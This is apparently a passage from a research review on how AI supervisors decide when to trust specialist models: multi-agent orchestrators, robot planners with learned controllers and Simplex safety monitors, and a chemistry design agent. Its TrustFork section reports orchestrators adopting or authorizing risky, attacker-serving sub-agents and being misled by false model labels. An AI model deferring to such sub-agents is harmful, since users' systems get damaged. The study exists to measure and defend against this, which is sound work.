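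Some of the remaining gap may be luck that no selector could exploit, as in the earlier coin-flip example. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found this with variants of a model that differed only slightly in their training. Randomly shuffling the stored responses among the variants reproduced much of the apparent benefit of choosing between variants.

Multiple-choice tests overstate how often a supervisor reading free-form reports will find a correct one among them, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually guess right. Chen put 130 multiple-choice science questions to 52 models, and each question got a correct answer from at least one model. He then gave the models 79 of the questions again without the answer options, and on 10 of these every model was wrong.

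A developer can't calculate the oracle's accuracy from how often pairs of models fail together, either. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of questions, and knowing whether one is wrong gives no information about whether any other one is. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, which would make the oracle 75 percent accurate, or on none of them, which would make it 100 percent accurate. In both cases, each pair fails together on a quarter of the questions. Chen therefore recommends directly measuring how often all the models in the pool fail together.

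### Choosing a sub-agent by its name

An orchestrator that delegates work often has only a list of model names to choose from. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 11 models delegate parts of long tasks to one another. When the orchestrators knew only the names, they chose the model with the best measured record for the required skill in 14.2 percent of delegations, compared with about 10 percent if they had picked at random. They also chose models from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as expected by chance. Letting them look up measured records raised the share of best choices to 29.5 percent, but the quality of the finished work did not detectably improve.

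Names can also determine which sub-agent gets to act. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a set of 1,890 tasks for studying this. Each task gives an orchestrator a job on a computer and four sub-agents to do it. One sub-agent has a risky goal, such as ignoring a danger or serving an attacker, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must authorize a sub-agent to make each change. It may see each sub-agent's model name, its tier (top model or cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. These labels are true in some tasks and false in others.

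The study covered 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrators with one of three harnesses, the programs that run the agents and pass messages between them. When evidence from another sub-agent contradicted the risky sub-agent, the orchestrator still adopted the risky advice or let the risky sub-agent carry out the work in 72.0 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48 percent for Minimax-M3 under one harness to 100 percent for Kimi-K2.6.

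This figure applies only to contradicted advice, which was uncommon. Mao and colleagues counted 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, out of 27,826 valid runs. With fewer than 50 such runs per system, the rates for single systems are probably rough. The rate also doesn't measure damage. Kimi-K3 had a rate of 92 percent but the lowest harm score of the eight orchestrators under its harness. A language model classified the runs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96.

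The eight systems that used the same harness, OpenCode, provide more detailed results. When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents and one of them recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0 percent. As in the tests with many answering models, a good answer was available much more often than it was used.

Consulting all four sub-agents still helped. In tasks where at least one sub-agent gave unsafe advice, orchestrators adopted it 63.8 percent of the time when they could choose how many to consult, and 33.5 percent when they had to consult all four. But the extra sub-agents did not always object to the risky response, so a supervisor that counted opinions would sometimes have become more confident in it. Evidence in favor of that response appeared in 39.0 percent of tasks under free choice and 64.5 percent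 with all four, while evidence against it rose from 16.2 to 35.2 percent.

The timing of a correction also mattered. The risk still spread in 13.4 percent of tasks when the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5 percent when it came afterward, even though the orchestrator eventually changed its decision in those later cases.

False labels changed which models the orchestrators relied on. The orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9 percent of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6 percent with reversed labels. Swapping the displayed model names raised the adoption of contradicted advice from 58.0 to 69.9 percent. The labels may not account for all of this, because in the paired examples that Mao and colleagues describe, the set of models behind the labels also changed, and the new set may have behaved differently.

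### Human experts and algorithms

A label can also describe the kind of source. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), Bo, Mok and Anderson adapted two experiments from research on people, who often distrust algorithms even when the algorithms are more accurate. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in mid-2024.

In the first experiment, eight models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 for each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane, diagnosing a disease and recommending music. Each model rated every task 100 times. All eight gave the human experts higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points.

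In the second, the prompt for each of six tasks listed ten past predictions by an expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. One of the two was right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model then had to bet 100 imaginary dollars on which would get the next prediction right. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that followed the record would have chosen each equally often. Instead, the models chose the algorithm about 70 percent of the time when predicting students' performance and whether offenders would reoffend. They favored the algorithm least on heart disease, choosing it 53 percent of the time and the expert 35 percent, and otherwise expressing no preference.

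Bo and colleagues also compared how often each model found the better predictor when that predictor was the algorithm and when it was the human. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly more likely to find the better one when it was the algorithm. The reverse was true in three. When both predictors were algorithms with neutral names, the models as a group had no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the bias.

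The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models saw a track record only when they placed bets. A model might reasonably rate a pilot above an unspecified algorithm at flying a plane, then revise that rating after seeing results. But the bets were often wrong given that record, and the smaller models made the most mistakes.

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The newer models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and their remaining bias toward algorithms was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The models' average trust ratings were close to neutral, but they now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. Developers therefore can't assume that a bias found in one generation of models will persist in the next, or even keep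 the same direction.

### When a label is evidence

A true label is legitimate evidence of competence if sources that carry it tend to be right on the kind of task at hand. With no record of past accuracy, a supervisor still has good reason to prefer a cardiologist to a film critic on heart disease, or a developer's top model to its cheapest one for a hard programming task. AstroSage's label was also true, but it described the model's subject, not its accuracy.

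Mao and colleagues assigned the risky goals themselves, so a sub-agent's model family gave no information about whether its advice was safe. Family does bear on independence, so an orchestrator should give less weight to approval from a sub-agent of its own family than to approval from an unrelated one. Corrections from another family carried more weight in TrustFork, where orchestrators still preferred the risky response after 3.3 percent of them, compared with 24.0 percent of corrections from their own family. Yet orchestrators favored their own family when they delegated work.

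As a record grows, the label should matter less. Suppose its labels lead a supervisor to expect 80 percent accuracy from an algorithm and 60 percent from a human expert. It can treat each expectation as n imaginary past cases, the method that Bhatt and colleagues use for starting assumptions. It then learns that the expert was right in 9 of 10 real cases and the algorithm in 5 of 10. Its new estimates are

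expert: (9 + 0.6n) / (10 + n)

algorithm: (5 + 0.8n) / (10 + n)

The algorithm stays ahead only if n is greater than 20, so the label has to count for more than twice as many cases as the supervisor has seen. After 100 real cases with the same success rates, n would have to be greater than 200. A supervisor that still bets on the algorithm at that point is relying on the label instead of the evidence.

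Specific evidence about one output can also outweigh a good label. Suppose a sub-agent's label gives its report a 95 percent chance of being right, or odds of 19 to 1. An independent reviewer who catches 80 percent of wrong reports and rejects 3 percent of right ones then rejects this report. The odds fall to 19 × 0.03 / 0.80, or about 0.71 to 1, which is a 42 percent chance of being right. If the label had supported only an 80 percent chance, the rejection would have lowered it to 13 percent. The label still makes a difference, but neither result would justify letting the sub-agent delete files that nobody can restore.

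Labels are also easy to fake, since an orchestrator usually sees only the name the harness displays. Proving the name is genuine solves only part of the problem, because an attacker can give bad instructions to a genuine model. When Mao and colleagues added such proof for one orchestrator, its harm score rose under all three harnesses, though only slightly under one.

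## Robots in which a planner supervises a learned controller

A sub-agent in TrustFork could change a file only after the orchestrator authorized the change. A robot's planner can't approve each movement this way, because the controller acts many times a second and the planner is much slower. On the simulated robot that Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, the controller took 400 steps in the eight seconds between two of the planner's decisions.

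The planner defers to the controller by letting it run, and overrides it by stopping it or giving it a different command. Overriding has physical consequences. Unlike a purchasing assistant, which can reject a calculator's total and write another, a planner that stops an arm halfway through pouring has to deal with a half-full glass and a tilted jug.

In recent systems, the planner is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The controller is often a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a short written command into movements of the arm and gripper.

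### When to interrupt a skill

The basic theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, described a skill, which they called an option, by three parts:

- The initiation set contains the states in which the skill can start.
- The policy chooses a movement in each state.
- The termination condition gives the probability that the skill stops in each state.

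A door-opening skill, for example, can start only when there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the skill stops when the door is open. In the simplest scheme, a planner chooses a skill, waits for it to stop and chooses another.

Sutton and colleagues asked when the planner should stop waiting. Suppose skill o is running and the robot is in state s. They compare two quantities:

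- Q(s, o) is the total reward to expect if the planner lets o run until it stops by itself, then goes on choosing skills in its usual way.
- V(s) is the total reward to expect if the planner makes its usual choice now.

The planner should interrupt the skill when

Q(s, o) < V(s)

Zhang and colleagues measured the advantage of intervening, which equals V(s) − Q(s, o) when intervening means choosing a skill again. Suppose a robot is reaching for a cup that has just rolled away, and the only reward is 1 for delivering it. If continuing the reach has a 20 percent chance of leading to a delivery and choosing again has a 60 percent chance, then Q is 0.2, V is 0.6, and the planner should interrupt.

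Sutton and colleagues proved that this rule never lowers the expected reward from any state, and that it raises the expected reward from every state where an interruption might follow. The proof starts with a planner that interrupts once and then goes back to waiting for skills to finish. Until the interruption, the planner behaves as it would without the rule. Interrupting then raises its expected reward from Q(s, o) to V(s). The same argument applies to each later interruption.

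In one example, a robot has to cross an open space using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for a different landmark. The best route that runs every controller to its end takes 600 steps. If the planner can interrupt the controllers, the robot cuts corners and takes 474 steps, while the shortest possible route takes 425. Interrupting saves 126 of a possible 175 steps. Each controller was heading correctly for its landmark when the planner stopped it, so an override doesn't have to mean that the specialist made a mistake.

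*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extended the interruption rule to tasks scored by average reward per step, which suits a robot whose work has no natural end point.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Q and V must be the true expected rewards, the skills and the planner's usual way of choosing among them must stay fixed, and the state must include everything that affects what happens next, such as the speed of the arm. The theorem doesn't require the planner to interrupt at every opportunity, so a planner that checks only every few seconds can still benefit. But its comparison must be correct when it acts, and if it takes two seconds to decide, the state may have changed by then.

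Estimation errors can make a planner interrupt too often. Suppose a robot stands between two equally good cups and every second estimates the value of fetching each one. Small random errors will favor one cup and then the other, and a robot that applies the rule strictly may keep turning back and forth. A developer could prevent most of these reversals by requiring V to exceed Q by some margin.

Errors can also keep a planner from interrupting when it should. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives an example with two skills. The better one earns a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and nothing otherwise, averaging 0.75, while the other always earns 0.5. The robot tries each skill twice at the start. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the better skill fails both times, which makes its estimated value 0. Even if the robot's exploration method then proposes trying it again, the interruption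 rule keeps the robot on the skill that earns 0.5. The robot never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate, so it loses 0.25 per step on average from then on.

The same refusal can save time when the current skill is the best one. Liu and Jing found both effects in a simulated maze where the robot learned its skills and their stopping rules together. With two skills to choose from, the robot reached the goal in 12 to 24 percent fewer steps using the learned rules than using the crude alternative of choosing a skill again at every step. With eight skills, it needed 11 to 37 percent more steps using the learned rules. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that a robot learning skills this way may learn to end every skill after a single step if nothing limits interruption, which leaves the planner doing the controller's job.

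### Estimating success before a skill starts

A planner can avoid some interruptions by not starting skills that are likely to fail. Google's SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, was an early system that combined a language model with this kind of estimate. It had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill it multiplied two numbers:

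- the probability that the language model gave the description as the next step in carrying out the user's request
- the estimated chance that the robot would complete the skill from its current position, which came from a network trained by reinforcement learning

The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, added it to the list of completed steps and repeated the calculation until the language model chose "done".

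Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot's hand is empty. The language model gives "wipe the spill" 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3. The chance of success is 0.1 for wiping, because the robot has nothing to wipe with, and 0.8 for picking up the sponge. The products are

wipe the spill: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

pick up the sponge: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The robot picks up the sponge, although the language model alone would have chosen to wipe. Holding the sponge makes wiping more likely to succeed, so the robot can choose to wipe next.

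The product is a reasonable estimate of how likely a skill is to make progress, provided that a failed skill makes none. But it treats all failures as equally harmless, even if one of them would knock over a second glass. Errors in the estimated chances of success change the ranking only if they favor some skills over others. Doubling every chance, for example, would leave the ranking the same. But if the robot's true chance of picking up the sponge were only 0.15, the correct product would be 0.045 and wiping would be the better choice, yet SayCan would still send the arm toward the sponge.

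Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM, a large language model from Google, on 101 requests such as "bring me a fruit". Human raters judged whether the chosen skills could fulfill each request and whether the robot did fulfill it. In a mock kitchen, 84 percent of the plans were correct and the robot fulfilled 74 percent of the requests. In a real kitchen, the rates were 81 and 60 percent. Without the estimates of whether each skill would succeed, only 67 percent of the plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The estimates helped most on 11 requests that tested whether the system understood the current state of the robot and its surroundings, raising the share of correct plans from 18 to 64 percent.

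The estimates also caused mistakes. Ahn and colleagues attribute 35 percent of the errors to them and 65 percent to the language model. One possible reason is that the estimate for a skill didn't always describe the controller that performed it. The controllers that learned by imitating people were more successful, but the estimates always came from networks trained by reinforcement learning.

SayCan's planner received the controller's estimate before a skill started and could not step in once the skill was under way. In a test with 21 requests that involved a drawer, every plan was right, but the robot fulfilled only 33 percent of the requests because its movements failed when chained together. Better estimates might have warned the planner, but it would still have had no other way to open a drawer. Some of these runs could have succeeded if the planner had watched each attempt and ordered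 another after a failure.

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes VINE, a later system that also scores what the robot might do next by its chance of success, but compares whole sequences of subgoals. Its planner learned from recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, including the failed attempts that developers usually throw away. Before the robot moves, the planner proposes several possible subgoals, predicts the scene each would produce, and repeats this from the predicted scenes. It then passes the sequence with the highest estimated chance of success to the controller.

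In one simulated task, the robot had to put an object into a drawer that already had something in it. It could push the obstacle aside, take it out or work around it, and small differences in the scene determined which would succeed. VINE completed 75 percent of these tasks. A version that searched in the same way but learned only from successes, and ranked the sequences by the model's confidence, completed 66 percent. On a task with plugs and power strips, the rates were 61 and 50 percent. The two versions differ in both data and scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how much learning from failures contributed on its own. But it suggests that a record of where the controller fails is a much better guide to whether a plan will work than the planner's confidence in it.

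The search took between 24 and 33 seconds, depending on how many subgoals the planner considered at each step. That is acceptable before the robot starts moving but far too slow while it is moving. Park and colleagues chose not to have the robot stop and replan because this would interrupt continuous motion. They also tested a lighter monitor that switches to the next-best plan when uncertainty in the controller's movements is high. In drawer scenes with unfamiliar objects, it raised the success rate from 67.5 to 74.0 percent. However, they had to set the monitor's threshold by hand for each task, and the extra computation makes it hard to use in real time.

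*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by searching only when the planner is unsure of its next command. One model then predicts what the camera would show after each candidate command, and another scores the predicted image. The paper argues for deciding carefully in advance because a planner usually detects a bad command only after the robot has changed the scene, and choosing a new command then doesn't undo the change.

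### Three ways to return control

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared rules for when the planner should look again. Their system repeats three steps:

1. The planner receives the task, a description of the scene and a record of its recent commands. It writes one command that the robot should be able to finish within ten seconds.
2. The controller carries out the command, using new camera images as it moves.
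3. When a stopping rule applies, control returns to the planner.

This is the options framework with a written command in place of a fixed skill, and the stopping rule is the termination condition. Hu and colleagues tested three such rules. The first returned control to the planner every eight seconds. The second used a success detector, which returned control when a vision-language model judged the command complete. The third returned control after the time the planner had estimated the command would take.

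In the main tests, a simulated two-armed robot worked at a table. It attempted five tasks in each of three categories, 200 times per task, with two minutes for each attempt. Short tasks had a single step, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Long tasks combined several of these steps, such as putting three cubes into the green cup. Reasoning tasks used indirect descriptions of objects, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". The planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, and the controller was a 3-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemini Robotics family.

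| What returns control | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval of 8 seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Planner's time estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

The success detector did well in all three categories. The time estimate came last in each, although its deficit on reasoning tasks is too small to matter. Hu and colleagues suggest that the controller's behavior varies too much for the planner to predict how long a command will take. The same command can lead to a grasp that works immediately or one that needs three attempts. The rule made little difference on short tasks, because the planner seldom had to issue a second command.

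Two oddities in the published figures make the detector's lead over the fixed interval less certain. In a separate comparison of memory lengths, what appears to be the same fixed-interval system scored 58.2 percent on long tasks, slightly more than the detector. The detector's score on reasoning tasks also matches, to two decimal places, that of the study's best overall system, which had a different kind of memory. Either oddity may be due to a copying error. The poor result for time estimates on long tasks doesn't depend on these figures.

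The length of the fixed interval also mattered, because with a long interval the robot often ran out of time on tasks with several steps. Shorter intervals generally raised success but required more calls to the planner. Hu and colleagues recommend 4 to 8 seconds as a compromise, which gives the planner at most 15 to 30 decisions in a two-minute attempt. The recommendation applies to objects that stay where they are, since the study assumed a static scene and treated the planner's delay as unimportant. Eight seconds may be too long between decisions if a person is reaching across the table.

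### How good the detector has to be

In the simulation, the detector received camera images and exact information about which objects were touching, which a real robot would lack. Under its instructions, for example, an object counted as picked up only if it touched the gripper and no longer touched the table. A camera may not show whether a cup is resting on the table or a millimeter above it. Under all three stopping rules, the planner's description of the scene also included contact information. With a fixed interval, success on long tasks was 52.4 percent with contact information and 38.8 percent with camera images alone.

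Hu and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the detector makes mistakes. They corrupted its output with a probability of 10, 30 or 50 percent. In one test the errors were premature reports of success, and in another they were missed successes. At 10 percent, the errors did no harm and even seemed to help slightly. At higher rates, premature reports of success lowered performance drastically, while missed successes lowered it only moderately.

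Returning control to the planner too soon should do little harm in itself, since shorter intervals generally helped. Hu and colleagues think the harm comes from the detector's message that accompanies it. The planner receives a report that the robot has picked up the cup, accepts it, and orders the robot to place a cup that is still on the table. This is a harmful acceptance of the detector's verdict rather than of the controller's movement. A planner that checked the new image before accepting the report could avoid it.

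Missed successes may be more harmful on a real robot than in this test. The simulated errors were independent, so a detector that missed a success would probably detect it at one of the next checks. Even with a 50 percent error rate, the chance of missing the same success five times in a row is only about 3 percent. If the arm blocks a real detector's view of the cup, the detector will probably make the same error at every check until the arm moves. The controller then continues with a command it has already completed, as it would under a fixed interval that is much too long.

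A planner's override is also useless if the controller doesn't respond to the new command. When Hu and colleagues gave a small controller extra training on demonstrations from the same simulator, success on long tasks fell from 41.3 to 7.5 percent. They think the extra training made the controller worse at following rephrased instructions. Using a larger planner made little difference. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* that working out exactly where the robot should grip an object doesn't help unless the controller understands commands about where to grip. They trained controllers to accept more precise commands, such as "move left" or a point in the camera image, and one of their planners issues a new command every five steps.

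In a small test on a real robot, Hu and colleagues used a success detector that had only camera-based information. The robot had to place three fruits on plates of matching colors, and it tried this five times with each system. The best planner-and-controller system placed 12 of the 15 fruits correctly, a basic one with a fixed interval placed 9, and the controller alone placed 3. In one run the robot misplaced a fruit, and the planner later had it corrected. The result supports using a planner, but the difference between 12 and 9 could easily be due to chance. Those two systems also differed in more than the stopping rule, so the test doesn't isolate the detector's contribution.

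### A simpler controller as a backup

A planner that runs every few seconds can't prevent a collision half a second away. Engineers handle this with *runtime assurance*, in which a fast monitor watches a controller they can't fully verify and can replace it with one they have verified. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation builds on it, Lui Sha described it in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The aim is to combine the safety of the simple controller with the abilities of the complex one.

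*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup controller need not offer the same functions as the learned one. A delivery robot's backup might only brake. Engineers have to prove that, starting from any state in a certain region, the backup will keep the robot safe. The monitor lets the learned controller run inside this region and switches to the backup before the robot can leave it.

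Suppose a delivery robot is moving toward a wall at a steady 2 meters per second, and the backup can brake at 2 meters per second squared. It needs

2² / (2 × 2) = 1 meter

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers another 0.2 meters between checks, so the monitor has to take over at least 1.2 meters from the wall. Now suppose the engineers can prove only half that braking force, because the floor may be wet. The backup then needs 2 meters, and the monitor has to take over at 2.2 meters. On a dry floor, the learned controller loses a meter of space that it could have used safely.

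This monitor estimates only whether the backup could still prevent an accident if the learned controller made a mistake. A planner that practices calibrated deference would instead estimate whether the controller is about to make one. The monitor may intervene when the controller was about to turn away from the wall, because waiting to find out would sometimes leave too little time to prevent a collision.

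*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) tested the design with a path-following controller trained by reinforcement learning. With the monitor, the robot stayed within the required 0.9 meters of its path. On one path, the monitor never had to switch, and the average speed of 0.543 meters per second almost matched that of the learned controller alone. On a square path, the monitor had to switch to the backup to keep the robot within the limit, and the system then stayed there for an extended period, with a dwell time of 12.45 seconds. A larger proven region would have let the learned controller run for longer. The system also ran on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Husky.

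*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) uses several verified backups instead of one to try to recover some of the lost performance. The system constructs a safe region to suit the situation while the robot is running, and can switch between backups during a recovery. It kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

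Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how bad the accidents it prevents are. Suppose a learned controller takes 100 seconds per delivery and has an accident once in 200 deliveries. A monitor prevents all of these accidents but raises the average delivery time to 115 seconds. Over 200 deliveries it adds 3,000 seconds and prevents one accident, so it is worth using if an accident is worse than losing 50 minutes of the robot's time. That clearly justifies using it to avoid hitting a person, but not to avoid dropping a towel.

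A Simplex monitor can protect only against dangers that engineers have defined using quantities it can measure, such as distance, speed or position. It won't detect that the robot is washing the wrong cup. A robot therefore needs both a fast monitor to stop dangerous movements and a slower planner to check whether the movements are accomplishing the task.

### Which interruptions were justified

The robot studies mostly report how often the robot completed its task, which measures the whole system but doesn't separate the effects of good and bad interruptions. The monitor that Park and colleagues added to VINE raised success by 6.5 percentage points, which would be 13 more successes in 200 attempts. It could have rescued 13 attempts and ruined none, or rescued 40 and ruined 27. In the second case, a more selective monitor could more than triple the gain.

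Counting interruptions also doesn't measure how often the planner overrides the controller. When the eight-second interval ends, control returns to the planner, which can check the controller's work and let it continue by repeating the last command. The planner overrides the controller only if it changes a command that the controller hasn't finished. A useful record would include these changes and the moments when the planner should have changed the command but repeated it.

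Hu and colleagues ran thousands of attempts in a simulator, so they could have measured how many of the changed commands helped by replaying runs with and without each change, as Zhang and colleagues did with household tasks. They would have needed to replay each version several times, because the same controller can succeed once and fail the next time. On a real robot, the planner could instead skip a random share of its overrides and leave the controller running when a failure would do no damage, which would show whether the overrides help on average.

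A safety monitor can be right to switch even when an accident is unlikely, so the share of switches that prevented an accident would be a misleading score. If 100 switches delay the robot by 15 seconds each and five of them prevent an accident, the switches are worth making as long as an accident would be worse than losing five minutes of the robot's time.

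## A chemistry agent that lost confidence in its predictor

A supervisor can accept one part of a specialist's output and reject another. *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Discovery, an AI system, did this while designing a molecule for a battery. It stopped relying on the exact values from one of its predictors but kept using them to compare molecules.

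The molecule was for a flow battery, which stores energy in two tanks of liquid. The molecule would go in the negative tank and take up electrons as the battery charges. The voltage at which this happens is its *reduction potential*. A more negative potential gives the battery a higher voltage, but if it is too negative, the water in the tank reacts instead. The chemists asked for a value between −1.2 and −0.3 volts, relative to a standard hydrogen electrode.

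Discovery's supervisor is a language model that directs sub-agents and calls tools. Its tools included separate trained predictors for reduction potential and solubility, and RetroChimera, which plans how to make a molecule. Discovery started from benzo[c]cinnoline, which has three fused rings, and looked for changes that would improve it.

### Four steps from acceptance to partial trust

The chemists knew that the potential predictor made large errors on molecules of this kind. They therefore included a reference value in the prompt, which put the measured potentials of benzo[c]cinnoline derivatives at about 0.7 volts. Discovery then worked through three rounds of design without supervision, and its trust in the predictor changed in this order:

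1. In the first round, it took the predictions at face value and used them to rank candidates.
2. In the second round, it tried to raise the predicted potentials, most of them near −2.0 volts, toward the target range. It also ran the predictor on benzo[c]cinnoline itself and got −1.998 volts. The reference value was +0.7, and the log calls the gap of about 2.7 volts "too large to proceed with uncalibrated screening".
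3. It then looked at the differences between predictions. These were consistent in direction, so it kept using them while treating the values themselves as suspect. It added that if the order also proved wrong, it should treat the predictor as unreliable for this kind of molecule and not try to correct it with a simple formula.
4. When it set minimum requirements for candidates, it included predicted solubility and ease of synthesis but left out the potential. By the third round, it was leaving that question to laboratory measurement.

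The conflict was in the prompt from the beginning, so Discovery could have found it in the first round. Cheng and colleagues describe the system as adjusting its trust as experimental evidence accumulates. In this episode, however, nobody had yet made or measured any of its molecules, and the only experimental evidence was the hint in the prompt.

### The missing minus sign

The hint was wrong. In their paper, Cheng and colleagues mark the reference value as an error, and it is almost certainly missing a minus sign. *Sulfonated Benzo[c]cinnolines for Alkaline Redox-Flow Batteries*, the study behind the campaign's baseline molecule, reports −0.84 volts against a silver chloride electrode, or roughly −0.64 on the hydrogen scale. In *Benzo[c]cinnoline Organic Anode Enables 1.3 V‑Class Alkaline Aqueous Batteries*, Walter, Park and colleagues (2025) used benzo[c]cinnoline itself as a battery's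 negative electrode, which also implies a negative potential.

Restoring the sign shrinks the gap Discovery found from 2.7 to 1.3 volts. Later measurements of compound 3, the design the chemists chose to make, showed a similar gap of about 1.15 volts. The predictor gave −2.04 volts and the laboratory measured −0.895. The target range is only 0.9 volts wide, so an error that large makes the predictions useless for deciding whether a molecule falls inside it. Discovery was right to distrust them, although it overestimated the error by more than a factor of two.

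Discovery was also somewhat lucky. It assumed the prompt was right and the predictor wrong, but both were wrong. An accurate predictor would have returned −0.7 volts, which is still 1.4 volts away from the reference value, and Discovery might well have given up a good tool. Asking the chemists to confirm their number would have been better.

### Accepting part of an output

Dropping the values but keeping the comparisons is a third choice besides accepting and rejecting. It can work because a prediction has three parts:

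prediction = true value + error shared by all the molecules + error specific to this one

Subtracting one prediction from another cancels the error they share. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilograms too high gives the wrong weight but still shows whether someone has lost weight.

The published measurements show how well this worked for the potential predictor. The table includes three molecules from ExLLM, an evolutionary search program that used the predictor's values as given.

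| Molecule | Predicted (volts) | Measured (volts) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from earlier research | −1.60 | −0.762 | 0.84 |
| Compound 3, from Discovery | −2.04 | −0.895 | 1.15 |
| Compound 20, Discovery's later redesign | −2.00 | −0.854 | 1.15 |
| S1, from ExLLM | −1.87 | −0.774 | 1.10 |
| S2, from ExLLM | −1.84 | −0.794 | 1.05 |
| S3, from ExLLM | −1.70 | −0.987 | 0.71 |

The predictor placed all six molecules outside the target range, but their measured values all fall inside it, so a supervisor that accepted the predictions would have rejected all six. Ignoring the predictor entirely would still have lost some useful information about the molecules' order. Leaving out S3, the predictor ordered 9 of the 10 possible pairs correctly, and the molecules in the other pair differ by only 0.02 volts in the laboratory.

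The comparisons mostly failed for S3, which has a different ring structure from the other five molecules. The predictor ordered it wrongly against four of them. The sizes of the predicted differences were also unreliable. Compound 3 was predicted to be 0.44 volts more negative than the baseline, but the measured difference was 0.13 volts. The comparisons were therefore useful for little beyond ordering similar molecules. Discovery had none of these measurements when it decided to keep the comparisons. It relied on the predictions being consistent with one another, which is weaker evidence because a predictor can be consistently wrong.

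Accepting the predicted values in full can push a search in the wrong direction. Cheng and colleagues wrote a scoring formula for a purely numerical version of the task, in which a potential of −1.0 volts gets the full score of 1. Compound 3 scores 0.12 on its predicted potential but would score 0.98 on its measured one. A program that maximizes this score using predicted potentials will avoid molecules like compound 3.

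Partial deference could help in other settings. The vibration predictor at the pumping station might exaggerate every bearing's chance of failure but still rank the bearings correctly. The supervisor should then ignore the probabilities and have the highest-ranked bearings inspected first.

### The wrong starting material

In the same campaign, Discovery accepted a serious error from another tool. RetroChimera proposed making compound 3 in two steps from a quinoline, a molecule with two fused rings. Compound 3 has three fused rings, and the proposed route only attached a side group, so it would have produced a different molecule. Discovery criticized the route for possible side products and rated it "proceed with caution", but it didn't notice that the route led to the wrong molecule, which it could have caught by counting the rings in the starting material.

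The error affected the design. Discovery set aside two rival molecules because their routes took more than five steps, and it built the third round around compound 3 as the easiest to make. In its instructions for that round, it called the method "proven". The prompt had asked for fewer than five steps, but the real synthesis took five by Cheng and colleagues' count, and their written procedures describe seven reactions.

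The outcomes probably differed partly because the prompt contained a number that contradicted the potential predictor but nothing that contradicted the route. For the route, Discovery had to come up with the right check itself. Cheng and colleagues conclude that its capacity for calibrated deference is "present but inconsistent".

### The first molecule and its replacement

Compound 3's potential was about 130 millivolts more negative than the baseline's, the improvement the chemists wanted. But in strongly alkaline solution, it gave its electrons back poorly. The peak current as electrons left was 0.18 times the peak current as they entered, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. None of Discovery's predictors covered this property.

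The chemists gave Discovery their measurements and ran three separate analyses. These produced three competing explanations and a list of experiments to distinguish between them. The chemists carried out the three experiments that Discovery ranked highest. Changing the speed of the measurement or the concentration of the alkali had little effect, but replacing potassium with sodium or lithium changed the result. This suggested that potassium ions were pairing with the phosphonate group that Discovery had added. The paper's supplement leaves open a second explanation, in which hydrogen atoms move within the molecule.

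All three analyses had recommended replacing the phosphonate with a sulfonate, which should bind potassium more weakly. The resulting molecule, compound 20, kept about 90 of the 130 millivolts and raised the current ratio to 0.38. Alkaline test cells using it lost about 0.41 percent of their capacity per day, compared with 0.74 percent for similar cells using the baseline. However, the baseline is about nine times as soluble, so a tank of it can hold far more charge.

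Cheng and colleagues also count Discovery's willingness to wait for these experiments as calibrated deference. This is a broader use of the term, since Discovery was choosing among its own explanations rather than deciding whether to follow a specialist.

### How much one campaign can establish

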